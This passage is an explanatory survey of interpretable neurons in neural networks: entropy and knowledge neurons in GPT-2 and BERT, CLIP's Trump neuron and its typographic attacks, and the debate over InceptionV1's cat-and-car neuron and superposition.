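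In later layers, a neuron's output vector was often a clearer guide to its function than the text that activated it most. Some neurons raised the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, while others, which Gurnee and colleagues call suppression neurons, lowered it. Suppression neurons fired far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. Someone who saw only the text that most activated a year-suppressing neuron would repeatedly see a year come next, and could easily conclude that the neuron predicts years. Gurnee and colleagues think that several neurons raise or lower the probability of the same tokens, which makes the combined estimate more reliable than any one neuron's.

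*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and that over 80 per cent of them remain universal at the next stage. It also found that ablating them makes predictions significantly worse, which is some evidence that they matter.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had some of the largest weights in the network, yet its output vector did less than any other neuron's to favour some tokens over others. Training penalises large weights, so a useless neuron should not have kept them. When Gurnee and colleagues forced this neuron's activation up, the model's next-token predictions became less certain, but the ranking of the tokens hardly changed. They named such units entropy neurons, after the standard measure of uncertainty.

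Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). Just before the final step, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. In a simplified case, the stream is (3, 0) and the final step uses only the first number. Rescaling to length 1 gives (1, 0). If an entropy neuron adds (0, 4), the stream becomes (3, 4), which has length 5, and rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8). The final step now receives 0.6 instead of 1, so every token's score shrinks to 60 per cent of its earlier value. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 2.4, 1.2 and 0. The first token is still the most likely, but its probability drops from 87 to 72 per cent.

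In the small GPT-2, the final step makes almost no use of about a dozen of the 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely along them. Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation, once with the rescaling free to change and once with it held fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons but a large one for six entropy neurons, so much of the entropy neurons' effect runs through the rescaling. They found such neurons in several families of models, up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, although the effects varied.

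The researchers also checked what one of these neurons does on ordinary text. In one example, the small GPT-2 confidently but wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes". The neuron fired there and reduced the penalty for the error. Across many tokens, it made correct predictions slightly worse and confident mistakes much less bad, as a hedge should. When the researchers fed the model a passage of 100 tokens twice, its predictions became very confident the second time. Stopping the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average then cut the remaining uncertainty by up to 70 per cent.

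Stolfo and colleagues describe a second kind, token frequency neurons, which move each token's predicted probability towards or away from its overall frequency. Both kinds have a job you can state in a sentence. But the standard ways of interpreting a neuron would probably miss an entropy neuron, because the passages that activate it don't have to share a topic and its output vector favours no particular tokens.

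### Knowledge neurons

A more ambitious claim concerned facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a Google language model that fills in blanks, and argued that a handful of neurons express a fact such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin". Their method gives every neuron a score for its contribution to the right answer:

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

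Here *a* is the neuron's actual activation, and *P*(*z*) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is *z* and the rest of the input is unchanged. The method raises the activation from zero to *a* in 20 steps and adds up the changes in probability. As written, the integral equals *P*(*a*) − *P*(0), the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero. If the model gives "Dublin" 50 per cent normally and 20 per cent with the neuron set to zero, the score is 0.3.

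For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. They then kept only those shared by most rewordings of the same fact, adjusting the required share until the average was between two and five neurons per fact. The small number therefore comes from how they set up the method and isn't a discovery about BERT. Across 27,738 facts, the average was 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts of different kinds shared almost none.

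Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. The first result partly follows from the method, which selects neurons for that effect. In a more independent test on web pages, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 on text that mentioned both halves of a fact, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on text that mentioned only the first half. For example, "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" activated the Dublin neurons strongly, while a sentence about enjoying Dublin didn't.

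Dai and colleagues then tried to edit facts in BERT by changing the output vectors of about four neurons. They subtracted the old answer's word vector and added eight times the new answer's. BERT gave the new answer 34.4 per cent of the time, but it never did so when they edited random neurons instead. They also blanked the 20 neurons most common among facts about birthplaces. BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, roughly doubled on birthplaces and rose by about 1 per cent on other kinds of fact.

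Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. It found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", about as cleanly as it finds neurons for facts. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used those words. It had the same effect on "scattered", which usually comes before plural nouns but isn't itself plural, as "scattered rioting" shows. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar.

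The edits also had weak effects. Suppressing the grammar neurons shifted probabilities but changed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite other researchers' tests, in which editing knowledge neurons worked between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They then examined ROME, a related method that rewrites MLP weights and nearly always changes the target sentence. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. After another edit to make it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues describe the neurons as holding "token expression patterns".

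How damaging this is depends partly on what one expects of knowledge. A network might store "Canada, capital, Ottawa" separately from the reverse, in which case the original fact would fail the same test as the edit. ROME also changes many weights at once, so its failures are weak evidence about single neurons. The "scattered" result is the better argument because it has neither problem. On Niu and colleagues' account, the neuron is still fairly easy to interpret, but its label claims less than the one the method would have suggested. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the idea of knowledge neurons to models that handle images and text, and researchers have continued to study how models recall facts in Llama.

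### From good cases to the typical neuron

Most of these neurons track something that helps with prediction in many places. Tone matters throughout a review, plurals turn up in most paragraphs, and a model can be overconfident about any prediction. A dedicated neuron is therefore much more useful for these properties than for one that matters once in a million tokens.

Researchers also found these neurons in the same way. Radford and colleagues picked the best of 4,096 units for sentiment, and Dai and colleagues picked the best few of BERT's 36,864 neurons for each fact. The cat neuron came from the same kind of search. Such a search finds only the best matches, so it would succeed even if nearly all the other neurons had no clear job. Gurnee and colleagues do report what share of neurons met their criteria, and they take it as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most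 of what a network does.

Their figure doesn't settle the matter either, because recurring across seeds and being readable are different properties. A neuron that only one of the five copies learned could still have a clear meaning, and the automatic tests covered few of the topics a neuron might respond to. To describe the typical neuron, someone has to draw neurons at random and score them all by the same standard, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for image networks. Tigges and colleagues list the sentiment neuron, knowledge neurons and universal neurons among the forerunners of their work, but none of these cases can support their claim, which is about the majority of neurons.

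## The Donald Trump neuron

The best-known readable neuron in an image network responds to Donald Trump. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described it in CLIP, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The neuron fires on photographs, caricatures and effigies of Trump, and on his campaign hats. Unlike the cat neuron and the curve detectors, it also responds to his printed name. Goh and colleagues also classified a sample of 50 neurons from the same layer, which gives some idea of how unusual the Trump neuron is.

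### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a piece of text. According to Fortune (2021), OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet. Each came with a caption or similar text, and training compares the two lists:

similarity = (I · T) / (‖I‖ ‖T‖)

*I* is the image's list and *T* is the text's. Dividing by their lengths leaves only their directions, so the score is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Three images and their captions make nine possible pairs, three of them right. Training raises the scores of the right pairs relative to the six wrong ones, and does the same with much larger batches. The finished system can sort images into categories it wasn't trained on. The user puts each category into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks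 the sentence that best matches the image (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*).

A network can sort ImageNet photographs without recognizing the people in them, but captions often name those people. The word "Trump" might accompany a news photograph, a cartoon, a puppet at a protest or a picture of a red hat. An image network that represents all of these with a shared feature will match more captions correctly. Writing inside the picture also helps, because captions often repeat it. A neuron that fires for the face, the drawing and the printed name is therefore useful.

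Goh and colleagues explain the neurons in much the same way. They add that networks trained on text usually learn abstract topics, so either CLIP's text side has to lose those topics or its image side has to develop visual counterparts. They didn't test this explanation by changing the captions and retraining, but they looked at an earlier version of CLIP that learned to predict the text word by word instead of matching it to images. Its features seemed similar, which suggests the captions matter more than the matching procedure.

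### What activates the neuron at each level

The researchers mostly studied a mid-sized CLIP model called RN50-x4. Its image side is a ResNet, and they looked at the roughly 2,560 neurons in its last convolutional layer. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it most, made synthetic images that activate it, and recorded which English words activated it most when shown as images. Ordinary synthetic images tend to mix a neuron's triggers, so the researchers developed a way to steer the image towards a theme, such as faces or text.

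Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the first of these neurons among the top examples. It responds to Spider-Man in costume, to spiders and to the printed word "spider". The group later found neurons for Jesus Christ, Hitler, Lady Gaga and Barack Obama, among others. But CLIP represents the vast majority of people it recognises with combinations of neurons rather than a neuron for each person. The Trump neuron, for example, helps to represent Mike Pence, Trump's first vice president.

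As with the curve detectors, the group sampled images across the Trump neuron's whole range of activations. They divided this range into equal steps, from the most negative value to the most positive, and drew a fixed number of images from each. They had to check millions of images to fill the most extreme steps. Cammarata then labelled about 650 images by hand without seeing their activations.

| Activation, in standard deviations from zero | What the images show |
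|---|---|
| Above 30 | Over 90 per cent are related to Trump |
| Positive, but weaker than for Trump | Mike Pence, Steve Bannon |
| About −2.5 | Black teenagers raising their fists |
| −4 or below | Rainbow flags, photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. |

Most of this neuron's activations lie close to zero, and a few are very large. This distribution is very different from a bell curve, in which a value 30 standard deviations from zero would practically never occur. The neuron also responds to "Make America Great Again" hats and to political messages such as "The Wall".

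The figures for Pence and Bannon come partly from a second test. Goh and colleagues searched the internet for pictures of eleven well-known people giving a speech at a microphone, kept only clear photographs of their faces, and measured the neuron's activation on each. Pence is therefore unlikely to activate the neuron only because Trump is standing next to him. They say the results roughly match an informal sense of how closely each person is associated with Trump.

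The negative end has attracted attention because it includes civil rights leaders and gay pride symbols, along with rappers and the video game Fortnite. The original sample had only four images about black or gay rights, so the group took the top ten search results for "black rights" and for "gay rights" and found activations of roughly −3 to −6. These negative values show which content counts as evidence against Trump in the neuron's input weights. But they were measured before the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so the rest of CLIP receives the same output from this neuron for a rainbow flag as for a game of Fortnite.

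The 90 per cent figure is the share of strongly activating images that relate to Trump, not the share of Trump images that activate the neuron strongly. Suppose a million images include 100 of Trump, and half of those barely activate the neuron. Those 50 would be among hundreds of thousands of other images with activations near zero, so a small sample from that range would almost certainly miss them. The search for speeches partly fills this gap, but only for clear photographs. Unlike the curve detector study, the paper gives no figure weighted by how often each activation level occurs.

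Weaker activations can have a different meaning from strong ones. The group also labelled more than 400 images for a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its strongest activations were for flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium strength, which is far more common, it responded mainly to people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top examples would have called it a neuron for a part of Africa and missed its more common response to ethnicity.

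Goh and colleagues judged 76 per cent of the 50 neurons in the sample to be interpretable, 18 per cent to be polysemantic with readable parts, and 6 per cent to be unreadable so far. With a sample this small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent. The judges were also the people who had found the neurons. When Zimmermann and colleagues later tested image networks on outside participants, the two trained in the same way as CLIP were no easier to read than GoogLeNet. But Zimmermann and colleagues didn't analyse the last layer separately, so both results could be right.

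### Halle Berry and the grandmother cell

Goh and colleagues compared their neurons with cells in the human brain. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues had recorded from single neurons in eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began (*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, 2005). Patients first looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers worked out which pictures had made a cell fire, then showed the patients three to eight different versions of each.

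One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the letters of her name. It responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. Such cells were rare. Of 993 units, some of which were small groups of cells that the electrodes couldn't separate, 132 responded to at least one picture. Of those, 51 responded consistently to different views of the same person or thing, and eight responded to both a person and the person's name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) uses different criteria and reports a higher share, with 86 of 314 selective units responding to both a picture and its written name.

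Newspapers and textbooks often call such cells "grandmother cells". Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969, in which a surgeon removes all the brain cells that hold a patient's idea of his mother and then moves on to grandmothers. Barwich argues that the term never acquired a clear meaning. It could refer to a cell for one's own grandmother or for grandmothers in general, and it was unclear whether such a cell would respond only to sight.

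Strictly defined, a grandmother cell responds to one person and nothing else. Quian Quiroga and colleagues said they were not claiming to have found such cells. Some of their cells responded to two people. They also noted that they had found a picture that activated each cell within a short session, which would be surprising if each cell responded to only one subject. According to Discover (2009), Quian Quiroga's group estimated that about a million cells respond to any given image and that each cell responds to a few dozen images. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, however, argues that the brain does use grandmother cells.

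The Trump neuron also fires for Pence, so it isn't a grandmother cell in the strict sense either. Goh and colleagues prefer to think of it as a visual version of a topic. Like the human cells, it responds to a subject in several forms and sometimes to related subjects. CLIP has no Jennifer Aniston neuron like the famous human one, but its neuron for the television series *Friends* fires for her.

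The human cells differ from CLIP's Trump neuron in how they form links. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, treat the human cells as building blocks of memory. A cell that responds to one person may start to respond to another after the patient meets them both at an event. CLIP's weights don't change after training, so its Trump neuron can't form a link to a new running mate. The human cells also respond to more senses. Some respond to a spoken name, and *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a cell that responded to a picture of a banana, the word "banana" and the smell. CLIP's image side receives only pixels, so it processes even a printed name as an image.

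The selectivity of the Trump neuron is better established than that of the Halle Berry cell, because Goh and colleagues could run millions of images through CLIP, whereas a patient sees about a hundred in half an hour. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether some of the human cells respond to a concept or to faces that look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject the second view, partly because the cells respond too late for visual processing.

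### Why Trump

Olah, who by then had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, talked about the neuron again in November 2024, in an interview in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said that Trump was the only person with a dedicated neuron in every network his group had looked at, while Obama and Clinton had one only in some networks. He guessed that this was because everyone likes to talk about Trump.

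That is a reasonable guess. The 2021 paper also says that whether a person gets a neuron seems to correlate with how often they appear in the data and how strongly people react to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues think that data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well. But frequency doesn't explain everything. Every model they examined had a neuron for Australia, while some had none for the United Kingdom. They suspect that a network can easily represent the United Kingdom with a neuron for Europe, while Australia has no similar larger group. The direct way to test Olah's guess would be to retrain CLIP without some of the Trump pictures.

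The networks he meant were also closely related. The paper's main survey covers four CLIP models of different sizes, which OpenAI had trained on the same data. The same neuron turned up in all four, so it wasn't a fluke of one training run. But this is much weaker evidence that artificial networks and brains develop the same concepts, an idea that Olah went on to discuss in the interview and called "wild speculation".

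Olah was describing a neuron in CLIP's image side, but Fox Business' *AI developers discover 'Donald Trump neuron', expert says* reported the interview as if he had been describing large language models. The image side takes in pixels and produces one list of numbers for each image. It never predicts a word, so it isn't a language model. CLIP's text side does process language, but the Trump neuron isn't in it. The neuron is therefore weak evidence about whether the neurons of ChatGPT or Claude are readable.

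However, language models can have neurons that link images and words. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* describes connecting GPT-J, a model trained only on text, to a separate image network through a single linear layer. One GPT-J neuron then fired most on pictures containing water and made words such as "swim" and "fishes" more likely. Nobody had trained the two networks together, so a network doesn't need CLIP's kind of training to have such a neuron.

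### Fooling CLIP with a written word

The case study shows what makes the Trump neuron fire, but not how much CLIP depends on it, because Goh and colleagues didn't ablate the neuron. They have better evidence for other neurons in the same layer. They built a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet categories that used only three neurons per category on average. The right answer was among its top five guesses 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent by chance. That is poor for a modern classifier but high for one that uses so few neurons per category.

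They also examined how the image neurons combine to match a sentence such as "I feel jealous". Neurons for success and for grumpiness contributed the most. To check such results, they fed CLIP a blank image, raised the activation of the neuron that contributed most, and confirmed that the image now matched the emotion word better. This tests cause and effect, but only in the last step of the network.

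The most striking evidence that some neurons fire both for a thing and for its name is that writing the name on something else can mislead CLIP. OpenAI gives the example of a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack, and they showed that a handwritten label stuck to an object can also make CLIP misclassify it.

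To measure how often it works, they printed a word eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always in the same positions. They counted it as a success if CLIP's first choice changed to the target category.

| Printed text | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
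| $$$ | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The group found "shark" by trying out category names, but they found the other three by looking for neurons that respond to particular kinds of text. "Meow" isn't a category name, and few people would have thought to try it on a classifier of photographs, so the attacks are a fairly demanding test of whether reading neurons can help predict the whole network's errors. The prediction was correct, but this doesn't prove that one neuron is responsible, because printed text changes the activations of many neurons and the group didn't repeat the attacks with the relevant neuron switched off.

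### Mixed neurons and missing ones

CLIP's polysemantic neurons respond to odd combinations of subjects. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to Christmas and "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. Cat faces and car fronts, which share a neuron in InceptionV1, seem unrelated, but subjects that share a neuron in CLIP often have one superficial similarity, such as the spelling of their names. The neuron then responds to each subject in other forms too. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined". They suggest that a network might treat two similar words alike early in training and never fully separate them, or that sharing a neuron might save space. They haven't ruled out coincidence, since so many concepts could overlap in some way.

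Other combinations reflect prejudice in the data. OpenAI reports a "Middle East" neuron that is also associated with terrorism, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. A short label can hide these associations, because a name like "Middle East" sounds like a single, harmless concept.

Some things CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify photographs they had taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood too. They searched for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one. They also couldn't explain the ability as a combination of neurons for things like "California" and "city". They think the information lies in a direction or in some more complicated structure. So even in a layer where most neurons look readable, reading them all would miss part of what the network has learned.

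### Neurons that act through later layers

The Trump neuron is at the very end of its network, where a neuron's effect on the output is fairly easy to trace. The effects of earlier neurons are harder to trace. Gandelsman and colleagues studied such neurons in ViT-B-32, a CLIP model whose image side is a transformer that treats patches of the picture as tokens. An MLP neuron in this model can add to the output directly, but the direct contributions of the MLP layers hardly vary from one image to the next. Ablating a neuron isn't very informative either, because other neurons make up for the loss.

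They therefore measured what they call the second-order effect, which is the part of a neuron's influence that passes through later attention layers and from there straight to the output:

effect = Σ (aᵢ × wₕᵢ) vₕ

The sum runs over every patch *i* and every later attention head *h*. An attention head is a component that gathers information from the patches. The neuron's activation at a patch is *aᵢ*, and *wₕᵢ* is the share of the head's attention that the patch gets. The vector *vₕ* is the neuron's output vector after it has passed through the head and the final step, and it is the same for every image. An activation of 2 at a patch that gets 30 per cent of a head's attention contributes 0.6 *vₕ*. If a patch gets none of a head's attention, the neuron's activation there contributes nothing through that head, however large it is.

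When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6 per cent. When they replaced the activations themselves, it fell only to 52.3 per cent. Replacing part of the neurons' influence did more damage than replacing all of it, because later layers could compensate when the activations changed.

On most images, they then replaced each neuron's second-order effect with its average, leaving it unchanged only where it was largest. Accuracy barely changed, so they conclude that a neuron's effect is significant for less than 2 per cent of images. A neuron this selective could still have more than one meaning, because ImageNet has 1,000 categories and 2 per cent of its images is enough to cover twenty of them.

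To find out what the neurons contribute, Gandelsman and colleagues described each one's main output direction as a sum of a few text descriptions. Many neurons combined different concepts. Neuron 2914 matched descriptions of stretch limousines, pinstriped suits, celebrity endorsements and the neck folds of a bullmastiff, as well as the single words "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet". The researchers present it as a neuron for unrelated things such as boats and cars. Most of the list might also be read as luxury, but the bullmastiff does not fit that reading.

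They also tested whether these overlaps affect what CLIP does. They looked up which words shared neurons with a wrong category, then had an image generator add the things those words describe to pictures of the right category. Out of 100 pictures of dogs, an average of 22.7 fooled CLIP into choosing "deer", compared with 6.3 for the best alternative method. With ships and trucks, 5.7 pictures worked, and none did with any other method. The success rates are low, but the mistakes that follow from the overlaps show that at least some of them are real. The test doesn't extend to the Trump neuron, which is in a different kind of network and reaches the output by a shorter route.

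## The neuron for cat faces and car fronts

Before CLIP, there was already a famous mixed neuron in InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors. This neuron, unit 55 in layer 4e (usually written 4e:55), fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years it was the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. *Zoom In*, which Nick Cammarata co-wrote, helped make it famous. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread it.

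### Ruling out a shared cause

The neuron had already appeared in *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about creating images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible. This kind of optimisation tends to settle on one sort of image, so a neuron with two triggers can look like a neuron with one. The article's remedy was to make several images at once and reward them for being different:

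objective = activations from all the images − similarity between each pair of images

To compare two images, the program measures how strongly each pair of units in a layer fires together at each position, and adds this up over each image. The sums don't record position, so moving a cat to the left hardly changes them, but replacing fur with metal does.

For one unit in a later layer, this produced several types of ball, which still amount to one idea. For 4e:55, it produced cats, foxes and cars. According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, neurons with several unrelated triggers start to appear one layer earlier, in 4d. The article also warns that forcing the images apart can add unrelated details, such as eyes.

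In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues added cat legs to the list of triggers. They concluded that the neuron wasn't responding to a feature shared by cats and cars, because the synthetic images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The program adds only what raises the activation. If the neuron responded to, say, two round shapes side by side, which would fit both eyes and headlights, the program should have drawn two circles and left out the whiskers.

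They didn't call every neuron with varied triggers polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that fires on dog heads facing either left or right, which they counted as one concept seen from two sides. Other neurons puzzled them until they found a single description that fit. One group responds to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Calling 4e:55 polysemantic therefore meant claiming that no single description fit it, which is hard to prove from pictures alone.

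### One weight for 25 connections

Polysemantic neurons make it hard to work out what a network's weights mean. If a neuron for wheels feeds a neuron for cars with a weight of 0.8, the weight clearly means that wheels are evidence of a car. But if each neuron has five unrelated meanings, that one weight stands for 5 × 5 = 25 possible connections, such as wheels to cars, wheels to teapots and spaniels to cars. Some of these may be useful to the network and others may be side effects, but they all share the same weight of 0.8. In a chain of three such neurons, two weights stand for 125 possible routes.

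Olah and colleagues thought the typical neuron was understandable, but they called polysemantic neurons a major challenge for the study of circuits. They hoped to "unfold" a network into one with a separate unit for each feature, or to train networks that don't mix features.

### The car detector and the dog neurons

Their second piece of evidence was a circuit. Layer 4c has a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. Its output goes to a number of neurons in the next layer that mainly seem to detect dogs, rather than to another car neuron.

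This suggested that the mixing had a purpose, because the network first had a clean car neuron and then mixed its signal with others. If the network had never separated cars from dogs, a neuron that responded to both might just have meant that it couldn't distinguish them. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. They said it works as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

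In an invented example, three dog neurons each fire at 1 for a different breed, and a car makes all three fire at 0.5. In a later layer, a car neuron adds the three values and subtracts 1. Another neuron, for breed A, subtracts the second and third values from the first. Both results then pass through a ReLU.

| Picture | Three dog neurons | Later car neuron | Later breed A neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
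| Breed A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The later neurons separate the car from the dog without a dedicated car neuron in between. But when both are in the picture, the car signal is three times as strong as it should be and the dog signal is only half as strong as it should be. A photograph of two dog breeds would also register as a car.

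Storing the car in the dog neurons helps the network only if a later car neuron reads the pattern across them. Olah and colleagues said that a later layer could recover the dog feature, but they didn't show a neuron that recovered the car.

### Front views and V shapes

Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination. He and Olah found the circuit in 2019. He says he never saw another of its kind and knows of no other published example.

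Cammarata also explains the dog neurons differently. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes how his team used AI agents to trace signals through the circuit and switch parts of it off. The team concluded that the neurons detect things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as a dog looking into the lens or a car seen from the front. The signal then goes to separate circuits for cars and dogs. On this account, the older synthetic images showed only dogs because the training photographs contain far more dogs than cars, and the optimisation got stuck on dogs.

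Showing that no neuron reads a pattern is harder than showing that one does, because the network could spread the reading over many later neurons, and a search for a single reader would miss it. But the original argument depended on a reader without identifying one, so this circuit was weak evidence for deliberate packing even before the new experiments.

Cammarata's account of 4e:55 is similar. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), another Chinese report on the essay, he thinks the neuron detects a sharp V that opens outwards. Fox faces, flames and some jets of water also activate it, while rounded shapes tend to suppress it. 高 reports that his team studied what suppresses the neuron as well as what activates it, and adjusted the optimisation to follow how real photographs activate it. He attributes the whiskers and fur in the older images to the method, because ImageNet contains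 so many cats and dogs that the program picks up their features while increasing the activation. The 2017 warning about stray eyes gives this some support.

Both sides agree that cats and cars activate the neuron, but they disagree about whether a V explains why. Many photographs contain a V somewhere, so such a broad label is easy to fit afterwards. Cat legs fit it less obviously than fox faces do. The study of curve detectors suggests a better test, in which researchers could draw plain Vs of different sizes and angles and check whether they activate the neuron as strongly as cat faces do. They could also try cat faces with the V-shaped outline covered up. Like the negative end of the Trump neuron, the round shapes help to show what the input weights favour, but the ReLU keeps them from reaching later layers.

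### Retraining the network

When researchers first studied InceptionV1's last layer, they found almost no interpretable neurons, and new readings of two examples wouldn't explain that. Cammarata blames the network's design and says weak tools made the problem look worse. In InceptionV1, information has to pass through each layer's neurons to reach the next. Many newer networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so information can also go around a layer.

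Cammarata trained a network of the same size on the same data, but with newer design features, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with residual connections. When he retrained the original design, its deep layers were messy again.

If networks mixed features only because they had too few neurons, a new design of the same size should have had the same problem. Superposition could still explain the result if residual connections free neurons from passing information along, which would leave more of them for features. ConvNeXt also differs from InceptionV1 in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered.

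Cammarata then varied the size of the network over a 300-fold range and says it stayed broadly readable throughout. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one that responded to many kinds of car. In larger versions, that neuron split into several for specific kinds. This matters because the two explanations make different predictions.

| | Superposition | Cammarata's account |
|---|---|---|
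| Fewer neurons | Each takes on more unrelated things | Each covers a broader group of related things |
| More neurons | Unrelated things separate | Broad groups split into narrower ones |
| A neuron's second trigger | Needs no connection with the first | Is a short step from the first |
| Later layers | Some neurons read the combined pattern | No neuron needs to read it |

He also ran a more extreme test on layer 3b of InceptionV1, the layer with the curve detectors. He cut it from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten were interpretable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons for round shapes replaced a larger set.

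This result fits Cammarata's account, but layer 3b was a favourable place to test it. Olah and colleagues had said that packing works for things that don't appear together, and curves and edges occur together in almost every photograph. Their theory therefore gives little reason to expect unrelated mixtures in this layer, however small it gets. The mixed neurons that started the debate are in later layers, which have to represent cats, cars and other things that rarely appear in the same picture. The 300-fold comparison is more relevant because it includes those layers, but it depends more on someone's judgement of what counts as readable.

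### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata calls his alternative recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one trigger and adds related ones during training, and these can lead to further triggers. In his main example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then also "diy", which contains "iy", and finally "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might find "iy" and "do it yourself" among its top examples and conclude that it had two unrelated functions.

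For example, a neuron in an image model might first respond to yellow rapeseed flowers, then spread to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs standing in flower fields, and end up responding to broccoli. Each step is reasonable, even though flowers and broccoli seem an unlikely combination.

Cammarata traces the idea to part of the 2021 paper on CLIP. He hadn't watched neurons develop during training then, but he has since followed the least readable ones he could find in a retrained InceptionV1. He says they grew to respond to related features in a way that made sense.

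The order of events during training is better evidence than a list of triggers from the finished network, because a person given enough freedom can connect almost any two things. Cats and catfish both have whiskers, and catfish live in rivers, so a neuron for cats and rivers would look sensible. To guard against this, researchers could mix the real pairs of triggers with random ones and ask judges who don't know which are which to rate how closely each pair is related. If superposition alone explained the pairs, the real ones should look no more closely related than the random ones.

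Recursive generalization would also ease the problem of the 25 connections. If a neuron's five meanings are all kinds of car, one description can cover its weight to the next neuron. The "iy" neuron is a harder case, because a name that contains those letters may have nothing to do with home repairs. Later neurons would still need to tell such names apart from home repairs.

Superposition doesn't have to be the cause of every polysemantic neuron either. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates polysemanticity, which is an observation about neurons, from superposition, which is one theory of its cause. Cammarata accepts that neurons respond to several things but disputes the usual explanation. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, partly agrees with him. She expects superposition in the residual stream of language models but not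 in their neurons, where she thinks it would cause too much interference.

### Who decides what is readable

The figure of 99 to 100 per cent comes from Cammarata's team's own assessment of whether neurons have a clear explanation. Zimmermann and colleagues instead asked online participants to predict activations, and the participants did slightly worse on a ConvNeXt than on InceptionV1, which was by then almost a decade old.

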